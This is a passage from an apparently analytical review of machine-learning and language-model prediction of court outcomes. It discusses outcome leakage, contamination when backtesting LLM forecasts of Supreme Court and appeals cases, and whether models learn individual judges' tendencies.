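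Documents written by the parties' lawyers can be more informative. In *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2022), Tippett, Alexander and colleagues used the briefs from 444 employment cases in American federal courts to predict whether a motion for summary judgment would succeed. The cases a brief cited were better predictors than features of its writing, such as sentence length and words like "clearly". Briefs that cited the same cases as many other briefs tended to win, while briefs with unusual citations tended to lose. The most successful model estimated each brief's chances from the results of other briefs that shared its citations.

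Medvedeva and McBride report a Matthews correlation of 0.48 for the study by Tippett and colleagues, compared with 0.37 for the best Brazilian appeals model. Tippett and colleagues take their result as evidence that good legal research wins motions, and propose a free tool to help people without expensive databases find the right citations. However, a lawyer with a strong case also has more favourable precedents to cite. The citations may therefore be a sign of a strong case, and if so, copying them into a weak brief would not help much.

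Documents by people without legal training seem to be less useful for prediction. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study by Branting and others in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against American lawyers. The complaint text alone gave a weighted F1 of 0.52. Adding codes that the association's staff had assigned to the allegations raised the score to 0.70, but in assigning them the staff had in effect done part of the legal assessment.

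Another approach, proposed in *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is to use the parties' evidence to predict what facts the court will find, and then use those predicted facts to predict the judgment. This is closer to what a trial lawyer does, but errors in the two steps compound. If a system predicted the decisive fact correctly in 80% of cases, and the outcome correctly in 90% of those, it would get both right in only 72%. A test that starts from the court's own findings skips the step of predicting the facts. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) predicts the next proceeding in a case rather than its final outcome.

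### The Employment Tribunal study

Researchers often have no access to earlier documents, so it would be useful to know how much damage leakage does and whether they can remove it. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested this on 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal. A judgment may deal with several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and the claimant may win one and lose another. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, and the other 11.7% had a different result, such as an order for more evidence.

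For each claim, the models received only a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 tokens (words or parts of words), not the full judgment. Language models had written both from the judgment, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summary. A language model also labelled the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert who read the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims. All the claims from one judgment went into the same set.

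The best model was a linear classifier that used 5,000 three-word phrases. For comparison, two PhD students specialising in employment law predicted the outcomes of the same test claims from the same short texts. The researchers also obtained predictions from DeepSeek, a general language model, although its training data may have included some of the published judgments.

To look for shortcuts, the researchers had DeepSeek go through the 5,000 phrases and mark those that might reveal the result. It marked 200, or 4%, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then trained one model on only those 200 phrases and another without those phrases. They also tested the original model with the phrases removed from the test claims.

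| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best model, all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Retrained without the 200 suspect phrases | 61.6 |
| Original model, suspect phrases removed from the test claims | 60.9 |
| Trained on the 200 suspect phrases only | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek, given five examples | 54 |
| Law PhD students | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, no examples | 47 |

(The paper says that all the models beat the human experts, but by its own figures DeepSeek without examples did not.)

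On one reading of these results, the model's success is largely an illusion. With 4% of the phrases, it reached 90% of its full score and beat two specialists. For 289 of the test claims, about a quarter, at least one of the PhD students marked the short text as seeming to reveal the outcome. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest. The exception counted only single words, so it couldn't detect a phrase like "judgment for claimant".

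The other reading is that the shortcuts hardly matter. Removing them from the test lowered the score by 1.4 points, and retraining without them lowered it by only 0.7. For plain accuracy on 1,128 claims, the 95% range would be about three points either way. Comparing models on the same claims is more precise, but drops this small are still weak evidence that the original model depended on the suspect phrases. Watson and colleagues partly accept both readings. They conclude that models use shortcuts when these are available but still find useful information without them, so researchers should check published judgments for leakage instead of abandoning them.

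Both readings depend on whether the list contains the right phrases. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers, and agreed with each other on only 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is little better than a coin toss. These figures are imprecise because the sample is so small.

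Some of the phrases on the list may not be leakage. The paper gives "unauthorised deduction from" as an example of leakage that points to a win. But an unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, and a worker could write those words on the claim form before the tribunal had decided anything. If claimants win wage claims more often than other claims, the phrase is a legitimate predictor. "Respondents failed to" could introduce a finding by the tribunal or the claimant's allegation that the employer failed to make adjustments for a disability. To the extent that the list contains phrases like these, the score of 56.1 overstates what a model can achieve through leakage alone.

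The PhD students' result also suggests that the suspect phrases did not simply reveal the outcomes. The students had the same short texts, including the suspect phrases, but scored five points lower than the model that used only those phrases. As with the Brazilian appeals, part of the model's advantage may come from base rates, in this case for different types of claim. The students had no training claims from which to learn these rates, and their instructions suggested spending about a minute and a half on each prediction.

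The list may also have missed phrases that do reveal the result. A tribunal can reject someone's evidence in many ways, and 200 three-word phrases will not cover them all. The retrained model could have used other phrases that carry the same information as the removed ones, in which case its score of 61.6 still benefits from leakage. Removing phrases also does not undo the judge's choice of which facts to include, since the summaries come from the judge's account.

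A test on the original paperwork would avoid these problems. Claimants start a case with a form called the ET1, and employers answer with an ET3. Both documents exist before the tribunal decides anything, but researchers can rarely obtain them.

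## Large language models as forecasters of pending cases

A general LLM needs no special training to forecast a case. Anyone can upload the documents, ask who will win and get an answer within minutes, for any court and any area of law. Prompted forecasts are therefore much cheaper than those from a fine-tuned model such as the one Stiglitz built, but they are also harder to test.

### Asking for a forecast

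Anyone using a language model to forecast a case must first choose which documents to give it. In The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026), testers uploaded the petition asking the court to take the case, both sides' main briefs, a volume of the case record and the transcript of the oral argument. Jenkins (2025), in *Can AI forecast California Supreme Court rulings?*, used only the argument transcripts from 25 cases. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, supplied only the names of the parties, the legal question and some background. The choice determines who could use the forecast, since a client deciding whether to appeal has no briefs or transcript yet.

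The prompt determines what the model returns. Zhang and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert forecaster and give it a cutoff date. The model must list the facts it relies on, with the date each became public, write a paragraph that cites those facts by number, and then give the probability that the petitioner will win. The National Law Review's prompt sets nine tasks, including a predicted vote for each justice with two or three sentences of explanation, a final vote count and a draft majority opinion.

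Under that prompt, the model also rates its confidence as high, medium or low. A Brier score requires a numerical probability, which neither these labels nor a vote count provides.

The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. Zhang and colleagues set this randomness to zero. Researchers can instead run the prompt several times and pool the answers. If five runs put the petitioner's chance at 55%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 80%, averaging them gives a pooled forecast of 68%. Pooling reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake that every run shares.

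### Why tests on decided cases mislead

Pending cases can take months to resolve, so researchers often test models on cases that have already ended. In this method, called backtesting, they give the model an earlier date and tell it to ignore everything that happened afterwards. The test works only if the forecast uses no information from after that date.

A model may have already seen a case's outcome in its training data. In early experiments, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones. GPT-5.4 may even have seen the outcomes of some of their recent Strasbourg cases, because its training data ran to the end of August 2025 and some of the judgments came out before then. Along with the court's account of the facts, the model received a list of the precedents the court had cited in its reasoning, and this list may also have hinted at the outcome.

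Even with this help, GPT-5.4 hardly beat the majority baseline. Raina and colleagues scored it on 22 of their 30 cases, and always predicting a violation would have been right in 17. The model got 18 right when it chose its own method and 17 with either of the more detailed prompts. A test that is open to leakage therefore doesn't always produce an impressive score. Twenty-two cases are also too few to show whether the model had any skill.

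Instructing a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably keep them out of its forecast, because models often can't determine when a fact became public. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open-weight model, whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla, using only what was public by 1 September 2018. Three of the seven facts in its answer described Musk's settlement with the financial regulator, and a fourth gave the size of the fine. The model dated the first three to late August, but the settlement came on 29 September.

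Web search can also expose a model to later information. A date filter is supposed to exclude newer pages, but websites often carry the wrong date and editors update old articles. Commentary published after the ruling can reveal the result even if the search tool blocks the ruling itself. Commentary from before the ruling is legitimate evidence, but it changes what the test measures, because a model may only be repeating what experts expect. Stiglitz excluded all outside commentary for that reason.

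### Measuring contamination

Zhang and colleagues developed a way to measure how far a forecast depends on later information. They split the model's written reasoning into separate factual claims and establish when each claim became public. They then rerun the forecast with different combinations of the claims and record how much the probability changes when each one is added. The average change, taken over every order in which the claims could be added, is the claim's Shapley value, a measure borrowed from game theory. The leakage rate is

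Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ ÷ Σ|φᵢ|

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim *i*, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim became public after the cutoff and 0 if it didn't. A rate of 46%, as in the Musk example, means that claims from after the cutoff had nearly half of the total influence on the forecast.

To isolate the effect of search, they used 827 questions, mostly unrelated to law. The answers became known only after all three tested models had finished training. Leakage was at most 0.6% without search but rose to between 17% and 19% with date-filtered search, so the filter was letting later documents through.

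### The Hargress appeal

One example is the case of Joyce Hargress, who claimed disability benefits because of diabetes, tiredness and anxiety. An administrative judge found that Hargress could still do unskilled desk work, and Hargress appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The cutoff for the forecast was 29 December 2017. The court upheld the denial of benefits on 27 February 2018.

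With only an instruction to respect the cutoff, Qwen3.5-35B gave Hargress a 0% chance of winning. Hargress lost, so the forecast received a perfect Brier score of 0. But all five facts in the model's reasoning described the court's decision, making the leakage rate 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was recalling the outcome rather than forecasting it.

They then added a check that rejected the five claims and made the model start again. This time it cited the administrative judge's findings and the appeals court's usual deference to such findings, all from sources dated 2015 to 2017, and gave Hargress a 15% chance. When date-filtered search was added, it retrieved records of the ruling and the forecast fell back to 0%. A check on the search results raised it to 15% again. The 15% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0225 and the 0% forecast has a score of 0, so ranking by score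 alone would put the legitimate forecast below the recalled one.

The model dated the ruling to 11 January, almost seven weeks too early, so its recall was not exact. It may have retained only part of the record or made up a decision that fitted the likely result. Either way, the certainty did not come from evidence available in December.

For legal cases as a group, contamination made much less difference to the score. These are the results for 100 cases with the same model:

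| Method | Leakage rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the cutoff | 11.7% | 0.185 |
| Instruction and a check on each claim | 5.6% | 0.187 |
| Date-filtered search | 32.5% | 0.165 |
| Date-filtered search and a check on each claim | 5.9% | 0.182 |

Zhang and colleagues describe all 100 as Supreme Court cases, although Hargress, their example from this set, is not one. If petitioners won two-thirds of the cases, a forecaster who gave them a 67% chance every time would score 0.22, so the model's advantage over the base rate was probably modest.

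Zhang and colleagues argue that court decisions depend mostly on precedents and statutes that are public long before the ruling, so a model gains little from later information. That is plausible, but their check covers only the reasons the model writes down. The ruling remains in the model's memory and can affect the probability without being stated. Similar scores with and without the check could therefore mean either that memory had little effect on the forecasts or that the check failed to remove its effect.

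Zhang and Stadie (*TEMPO*, 2026) tried to train models to use only facts from before a cutoff date. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question. If any answer in the group contains a fact from after that date, the reward for each answer depends only on how many such facts it contains: 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. The model earns rewards for accuracy only when no answer in the group contains a later fact. Across stock rankings, athletes' salaries and court cases, this training reduced leakage of later facts from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

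Zhang and Stadie also set aside 90 court cases whose outcomes became known only after February 2026, the training cutoff of the newer of their two models, so that model can't have memorised them. Comparing scores on old and new cases tests for memorisation more directly than reading the model's reasons does, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

### Tests on recent Supreme Court terms

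The highest published scores for prompted models come from *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (Haim and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 2023 term. Stiglitz reports that the several general models tested predicted between 76% and 82% of case outcomes correctly. That was slightly below the human crowd's score for the same term and about the same as the score of Stiglitz's fine-tuned model for the following term.

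Stiglitz does not name the models. The last rulings of the 2023 term came out in the summer of 2024, so any model trained on later text may have learned the results. A score of 82% also doesn't mean much without the reversal rate for that term. The best and worst models differ by only about three cases in a term of about 55, and picking the best of several models after seeing their scores probably overstates how well it would do on new cases.

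In *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, SCOTUSblog editor Isgur describes an informal test of a language model's ability to predict vote margins. Isgur gave a popular but unnamed model the briefs from every case in the 2024 term. It predicted a unanimous court in 21% of cases and a 6–3 split in 42%. Of the actual decisions, 42% were unanimous and 15% were 6–3. Isgur blames news coverage, which increasingly describes the court in party terms and supplies much of the text that models learn from.

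The figures concern the size of the majority, which a model can get wrong while still picking the winner, so they do not establish Isgur's conclusion that language models are very bad at predicting the court's decisions. The wrong margins do suggest that the model was not simply recalling the rulings, because it would then have given the right ones.

Stillwell and Harrington found the same bias in a larger test on the next term. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every case argued on the merits in October Term 2025. All four models came out before the term began, so their original training can't have included its rulings, and a model without web access could not have looked them up. Prior knowledge of the rulings is therefore much less likely to affect the results than in a backtest on the 2023 term.

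The models predicted too many splits along ideological lines, especially in politically charged cases that the court later decided on narrow, technical grounds. Stillwell and Harrington attribute much of the models' accuracy on individual votes to the justices' ordinary ideological alignment.

Suppose a model predicts that the six conservative justices will vote to reverse and the three liberals to affirm. If the court splits that way, the model gets all nine votes right. If the court reverses unanimously, the model still gets the outcome and six of the nine votes right, although it misjudged how contentious the case was. Someone who knew only which president had appointed each justice could score just as well. The fair baseline for predicting votes is therefore a rule based on ideology, and a model shows skill in reading a case when it correctly predicts that a justice will break from the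 usual ideological pattern.

These four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations, so the results may understate what current models can do. More capable models might still be biased towards predicting party-line splits if that bias comes from how people write about the court.

### The Economist's SCOTUSbot

The Economist began publishing forecasts from a tool called SCOTUSbot in the summer of 2025. The Economist first used models to forecast headline cases from the term that was ending, then added several cases from the 2025 term. Good Judgment Open invited the public to compete against the models in its *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, with a closing date of 1 July 2026.

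Before the Supreme Court ruled on President Trump's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* reported that SCOTUSbot predicted he would lose 8–1. The administration did lose, and Feldman notes that justices from both ideological blocs supported the judgment. So SCOTUSbot was right not to predict a party-line vote in a very political case. But picking the winner was not difficult, since a Washington Post analysis cited by Feldman had rated the administration's chances as extremely low even before the argument.

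Headline cases are a poor sample for comparing how well models and people forecast. They attract far more commentary than ordinary cases, so both can draw on plenty of expert opinion. A handful of these cases is also too few to distinguish skill from luck.

In April 2026, Justice Sotomayor told law students that AI's success at predicting Supreme Court rulings "shows we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*.

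### The *Chatrie* forecasts

The National Law Review published its test on 17 June 2026, while *Chatrie v. United States* was pending. The geofence warrant in that case had given police Google's location records for phones within 150 metres of a robbery in Virginia. The federal appeals court had voted 14–1 to uphold Chatrie's conviction, though its judges split evenly on whether obtaining the records counted as a search.

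Three legal platforms, CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé, received the same documents and prompt. All three predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse. Two predicted a 5–4 vote, with Roberts and Gorsuch joining the three liberal justices. The third also put Kavanaugh and Barrett in the majority, making it 7–2. The National Law Review does not say which platform gave which answer or which language models the platforms used.

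The court ruled 6–3 for Chatrie on 29 June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Kagan wrote the majority opinion and Alito wrote in dissent. All three platforms predicted both justices' votes correctly, but given the 6–3 split, each must have been wrong about at least one other justice.

The platforms were less accurate about the court's reasoning. They expected the majority to object to the warrant, chiefly because no judge had supervised the later steps in which police narrowed the list of phones and obtained names. But Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. The platforms' reasoning would have misled a lawyer advising a client on whether geofence warrants are still lawful.

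The three platforms' prediction of the winner was still more accurate than the Associated Press's reading of the oral argument. But always predicting reversal would also have been right, and the matching answers may not be independent forecasts, because companies often build legal platforms on the same few general models. The National Law Review stresses that one case with one run per platform can't establish reliability.

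*Chatrie* also shows why the pooling rule matters. Taking the most common prediction for each justice gives 5–4. Averaging the predicted number of votes to reverse gives 5.7, which rounds to the actual 6–3. Someone who chose the rule after the decision could report either a correct or an incorrect margin from the same three answers.

### What a clean test requires

A clean test requires the researcher to publish dated forecasts before the ruling. Testing an old model on newer cases keeps the rulings out of its training data, but the researcher can still try many prompts and report only the best one. To prevent this, the researcher should publish the exact model version, the documents, the prompt, the number of runs and the pooling rule along with the forecasts.

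It should also say how unusual results will count. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment* reports that the court "vacated" the lower ruling in *Chatrie*, while the Wisconsin State Public Defender calls the result a reversal. Researchers usually count both as a win for the petitioner, but they need to choose a rule before they know which choice helps the model.

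The test should cover every case in the term, with separate scores for forecasts made before and after oral argument. The researcher should compare the model's outcome forecasts with always predicting reversal, its probabilities with the historical reversal rate, and its vote forecasts with a rule based on the justices' ideology.

One term is probably not enough to show that a model is more accurate than always predicting reversal. Suppose a model predicts affirmance in a fifth of cases and is right in three-quarters of those. It would be ten percentage points more accurate than that baseline, a substantial improvement. But to have a good chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck, a researcher would need about 30 predicted affirmances, which means roughly 150 cases, or nearly three terms.

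Such a long test is awkward because AI companies replace their models several times before it ends. Researchers can partly solve this by adding each new model when it comes out and scoring it only on cases that are still pending, while they keep testing the older models for comparison. The term that opened in October 2026 allows such a test, but most of its rulings won't come until 2027.

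## What models learn about individual judges

Lawyers often ask which judge has a case before predicting its outcome. At the US Supreme Court, a model can learn how the justices differ because the same nine people vote on nearly every case. Most other courts assign each case to one judge or a small panel, so nobody finds out how another judge would have decided it. A model can still look for judge-specific patterns, which are patterns in one judge's decisions that don't hold for other judges. But judges also hear different cases, in different places and years, which can produce such patterns even if the judges would all decide the same case the same way.

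### How a judge's identity enters a model

The most direct way for a model to learn about individual judges is through an input field about the judge. The random forest that predicted Supreme Court decisions used the justice's identity as a feature, and Lera and colleagues gave their model each judge's past win rates.

Deleting a judge's name from a decision does not always hide who wrote it, because judges have their own ways of writing. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) studied 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. In one experiment, software sorted 592 decisions by six judges into two groups by the similarity of their wording, without using the judge or the outcome as a label. Three of the judges had rejected every claim, and the other three had granted more than average. Decisions by the three strict judges made up 86% of one group, and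 decisions by the three lenient judges made up 98% of the other. Writing style may explain this, but so may the outcomes, because rejections tend to discuss whether the claimant was believable and so resemble each other whoever writes them.

Court and date can also reveal the judge. If one judge presided over most family appeals in Nancy from 2007 to 2015, a model given the city and the year has nearly the same information as one given the judge's name. Likewise, the name alone gives a model the city and the period.

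### Surnames at the Strasbourg court

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling tested how much a model could predict from judges' names alone. They took the balanced sets of Strasbourg cases from their text experiments and replaced each text with a list of the judges who heard the case. The lists covered 185 judges from the court's whole history. For each article of the Convention, a linear classifier learned a weight for every surname.

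The model that used the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the models that used the text and 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the judges in the chamber influence the decision "to a large extent". The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the surnames also contain information about the country and the period.

A Strasbourg chamber has seven judges, and one of them is always the judge elected for the state accused of the violation. The Polish judge therefore sits in every chamber case against Poland, but only in some of the cases against other countries. Each country has one judge at a time, now for a single nine-year term, so a surname also narrows the date. Several surnames narrow it further and may show which of the court's five sections heard the case. If the court found violations more often against some states, or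 in some years, the classifier could use the surnames to predict outcomes even if all 185 judges would have decided every case identically.

The classifier also used only the chamber's decision, not the judges' individual votes, so a judge who always dissented would get the same weight as colleagues who were always in the majority. For example, the Polish judge Lech Garlicki sat in 44 of the cases on the right to an effective remedy, and the chamber found no violation in 38. That could reflect his views, his colleagues' views or the kinds of complaint his section received. A useful check would be to train a model on only the respondent state and the year, then see whether adding surnames improves it.

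### Thirteen French judges

Zambrano designed a study to find judge-specific patterns. It covers appeals about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider in these cases but doesn't rank them. The data contain 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases, with a separate ruling for each child. The courts placed 67% of the children with the mother and 22% with the father, and ordered shared custody for 10%.

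Zambrano used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to turn each judgment into a list of facts, including what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse or neglect, and practical matters such as housing and the distance to school. Because French law forbids profiling named judges, Zambrano replaced the names with pseudonyms. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of the thirteen presiding judges with more than 300 rulings, and a pooled model on the 11,975 rulings by the other judges. Zambrano repeated this with three algorithms (random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines) and two ways of balancing the outcomes during training.

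The best single-judge model had a macro-F1 of 92.85, while the best pooled model had 82.63. Zambrano presents this as support for legal realism, the view that judges' own attitudes, and not legal rules alone, shape their decisions.

The comparison is much weaker than it looks. The score of 92.85 comes from a support vector machine tested on 63 rulings by Judge Orillon, and the 82.63 comes from boosted trees tested on 2,376 rulings by other judges. The Orillon model predicted 60 of the 63 rulings correctly. With the other method of balancing the outcomes, it predicted 57 correctly and its score fell to 86.54, so a difference of three rulings changed the score by more than six points. Only seven of the 63 rulings ordered shared custody, but that outcome counts for a third of the macro-F1 score.

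Choosing the highest score from many small tests also favours the single-judge models. In each of the six combinations of algorithm and balancing method, between six and eleven of the 13 single-judge models scored higher than the pooled model. In the set of runs that produced the score of 82.63, seven of the 13 scored lower than the pooled model.

Each model in these comparisons was tested on different cases, and some judges may have had easier ones. Zambrano's cross-judge results are fairer because they come from testing every model on every judge's cases. The table gives the macro-F1 from those results, in percent, averaged over the 13 judges.

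| Algorithm | Judge's own model | Pooled model | Another judge's model | Own model beat pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 13 of 13 |
| Boosted trees | 81.9 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector machine | 83.3 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 9 of 13 |

(In Zambrano's results for boosted trees, the row for one judge repeats the random forest figures. The averages here use that judge's score from another table and leave out the rest of the row.)

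On the same cases, a judge's own model usually scored higher than the pooled model, by three to six points on average, even though it was trained on a few hundred rulings instead of thousands. This is some evidence that it had learned something specific to that judge. The exceptions include Orillon, on whose cases the pooled support vector machine scored 88.59 and the judge's own scored 86.54.

However, most of what the models learned was not specific to one judge. With random forests, a model trained on a different judge's cases did almost as well as the pooled model. A model trained on the cases of a judge in Besançon scored 92.14 on those of a judge in Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, while the model trained on the Réunion judge's own cases scored 84.68. Chance probably explains much of this result, since there were only 72 test rulings, but the same is true of the 92.85.

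Siblings split between the training and test sets may explain part of the remaining advantage. Siblings usually share parents, a home and a history, and courts often place them together. Zambrano does not mention keeping them in the same set, and each judge's test set contains almost exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, as it would if rulings had been drawn individually. A judge's own model could then have been trained on the ruling for one child and tested on the ruling for that child's sister. The pooled model had no such help, because it was trained only on other judges' rulings. Repeating the experiment with whole families kept together would show how much of the three to six points remains.

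The court is another possible explanation. Eleven of the 13 judges sat in only one city, so a model of one of those judges also reflects the local court, its usual lawyers and the period. *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* (2020), a study of another type of French family dispute, lists judge, lawyer and court effects as separate possibilities.

Zambrano's figures allow a rough test of this, because three of the judges sat in Caen (one of them also in Lyon). Averaged over the three algorithms, models trained on a judge's own cases scored 82.8 on that judge's cases. Models trained on Caen colleagues scored 80.4, and models trained on judges from elsewhere scored 77.3. The colleagues' models therefore had more than half of the advantage that the judges' own models had over outside models. Three judges are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the order was the same with each algorithm.

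Zambrano chose facts that the parties could know in advance, but the language model extracted them from the finished judgments, so they also leak some information about the outcome. One of these facts, whether the father is a fit parent, is a question the court had to answer. The task is therefore outcome categorisation, and a model of an individual judge might partly learn how that judge describes a parent who is about to lose.

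Zambrano also examined which facts each model relied on. The parents' requests and the child's wishes mattered most in every judge's model, accounting for 43–57% of the total importance, compared with 59% in the pooled model. Removing them lowered some scores by as much as 30 points. The importance of practical matters varied more, from 9% to 31%, and Zambrano takes this as a sign that judges reason differently. The variation could also arise because importance scores from a few hundred rulings are unstable, or because judges in a city and a rural area may face different practical problems.

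### Six Canadian judges

Outcomes varied much more in the refugee decisions that Barale and colleagues studied, where some judges granted none of the claims in the data and others granted all of them. The tribunals rejected 72.9% of claims in the full data. Barale and colleagues trained random forests to predict the result from various groups of features, then did the same for the six judges with extreme grant rates.

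| Features | F1, all judges | F1, six judges | Test accuracy, all judges | Test accuracy, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 61.6 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Dates, city, judge and type of hearing | 80.7 | 87.4 | 73.4 | 79.0 |
| Legal grounds, credibility and other reasons | 82.1 | 83.3 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| Everything | 89.8 | 93.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 |

In the model that used all the features, the hearing date was the most important. The judge's identity also ranked above the legal grounds for protection, such as religion or political opinion. Zambrano cites the study as further evidence for a judge effect, and argues that the rise in F1 from 89.8 to 93.8 shows that the model learned the habits of six very consistent judges.

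The accuracy figures don't fit that account, because test accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.0% with all the features. The F1 and accuracy columns also can't come from the same predictions, because macro-F1 for a yes-or-no outcome is never higher than accuracy. The F1 scores probably come from cross-validation during training, when the researchers duplicated cases with one outcome to balance the data. If copies of the same case fell on both sides of a split, they would have raised the scores.

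Even a real rise would not have been surprising. Barale and colleagues picked three of the judges because they had rejected every claim, so the judge's identity was bound to predict the outcome in those cases. Choosing the judges with the highest and lowest rejection rates could create the same effect in any large court.

On its own, the judge's identity was the weakest group of features. Its accuracy was 73.2%, barely above the 72.9% from always predicting rejection. A feature can rank high in importance in a random forest and still predict little alone, partly because it may be useful only in combination with others. The usual importance score also tends to be higher for features with many possible values, such as dates and judge numbers, because the trees have more places to split the data.

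A date can also matter for good legal reasons. Conditions in refugees' home countries can change quickly, and so can the mix of claimants' nationalities. The grant rate in the data was 2.5% in 2000 and 40.1% in 2012. Some of that change may come from which decisions were published, since the collection is only a sample.

Barale and colleagues found that claims by children and by LGBTQ people went disproportionately to the three judges who rejected everyone. These claimants did better before the three lenient judges, by 20% for children and 54% for LGBTQ people. Zambrano treats this as proof that the outcome depends on which judge a claimant happens to get. Barale and colleagues infer that the tribunals did not assign cases randomly, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the claims that reached the lenient judges may have been stronger.

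### Comparing regions in China

Researchers can compare groups of judges in the same way. Two thieves in different Chinese regions each stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan, but one received six months in prison and the other received nine. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used these cases in *Equality before the Law* to introduce a measure of how much sentencing differs between regions. They trained a separate model on criminal cases from each of seven regions, gave all seven models the same test cases and compared their predicted sentences.

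The disagreement on a case is the standard deviation of the seven predictions divided by the spread of real sentences. The measure is the average disagreement over all test cases, so 0.5 means the models typically differed by half the spread of real sentences.

The models would disagree somewhat even if every region sentenced identically, because each is trained on different cases. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. To estimate how much disagreement to expect, they also randomly split one region's cases into seven groups and trained a model on each.

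| Crime | Seven regions | Seven groups within one region |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 |
| Traffic offences | 0.553 | 0.127 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 |

The second column matters more for interpreting the result. For fraud, about four-fifths of the apparent disagreement between regions also appeared within one region, where regional differences could not have caused it. For traffic offences, less than a quarter did. Zambrano's study has no such control. Randomly dividing one judge's rulings into groups and training a model on each would show how much two models of the same judge disagree.

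A later experiment in the same paper complicates the result for theft. Wang and colleagues trained the part of the model that processes the text on all seven regions together, and only the final step on each region separately. Disagreement fell from 0.376 to 0.056, and the average error in predicted sentences fell from 6.7 months to 5.2. They present this as a way to remove bias from models. The drop in disagreement also suggests that much of the original disagreement came from differences in how the models processed the text, not from harsher or milder sentencing, since the final step could still have learned that a region's sentences were longer. Wang and colleagues don't settle what caused the regional differences, but they mention local economies, public opinion and differences between judges as possible causes.

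### Why prediction cannot show that the judge mattered

Suppose Judge Adams grants 60 of 100 asylum claims and Judge Brown grants 30 of 100. A model given only the judge's name would predict a grant in every Adams case and a denial in every Brown case, and would be right in 130 of the 200 cases, or 65%. Always predicting denial would be right in 55%.

Now suppose that both judges grant 70% of strong claims and 20% of weak ones. Adams heard 80 strong claims and 20 weak ones, so she granted 56 + 4 = 60. Brown heard 20 strong claims and 80 weak ones, so he granted 14 + 16 = 30. If they had exchanged cases, their grant rates would have switched too. The model does predict outcomes with 65% accuracy, even though which judge heard a claim had no effect on its chances.

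Adding the strength of each claim to the model would correct the error in this example. But the data never contain everything that makes a claim strong, such as how convincing a witness was. Even a model with many features may therefore attribute differences in outcomes to the judge when they come from the cases.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare judges without measuring the strength of the claims they hear. If a clerk assigns cases to judges Adams and Brown at random, both will receive about the same mix of strong and weak cases, even when the cases differ in ways nobody has recorded. If their grant rates then differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the judges or from something that comes with them, such as the way they run a hearing.

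### The American asylum study

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, used this approach on a large scale. Their data included about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges over four and a half years. Administrators in each immigration court assign cases to even out the workload, without regard to the merits of the case. There are small exceptions, such as courts that send unaccompanied children to a particular judge, and a case that returns to the court usually goes to the judge who had it before.

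The researchers compared judges in the same court who were deciding claims by people from the same country. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Comparing the highest and lowest of two dozen judges exaggerates the gap, but chance could not produce one this large. Even if each judge had decided only 50 such cases, the typical error in the difference would be about 6 percentage points, far less than the observed 83. Half of the Miami judges also had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average.

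The study found similar gaps among asylum officers, who decide many claims before they reach a court. In one regional office, the average grant rate for Chinese applicants was 15%. One officer there decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none. At the average rate, that officer would have granted about 41.

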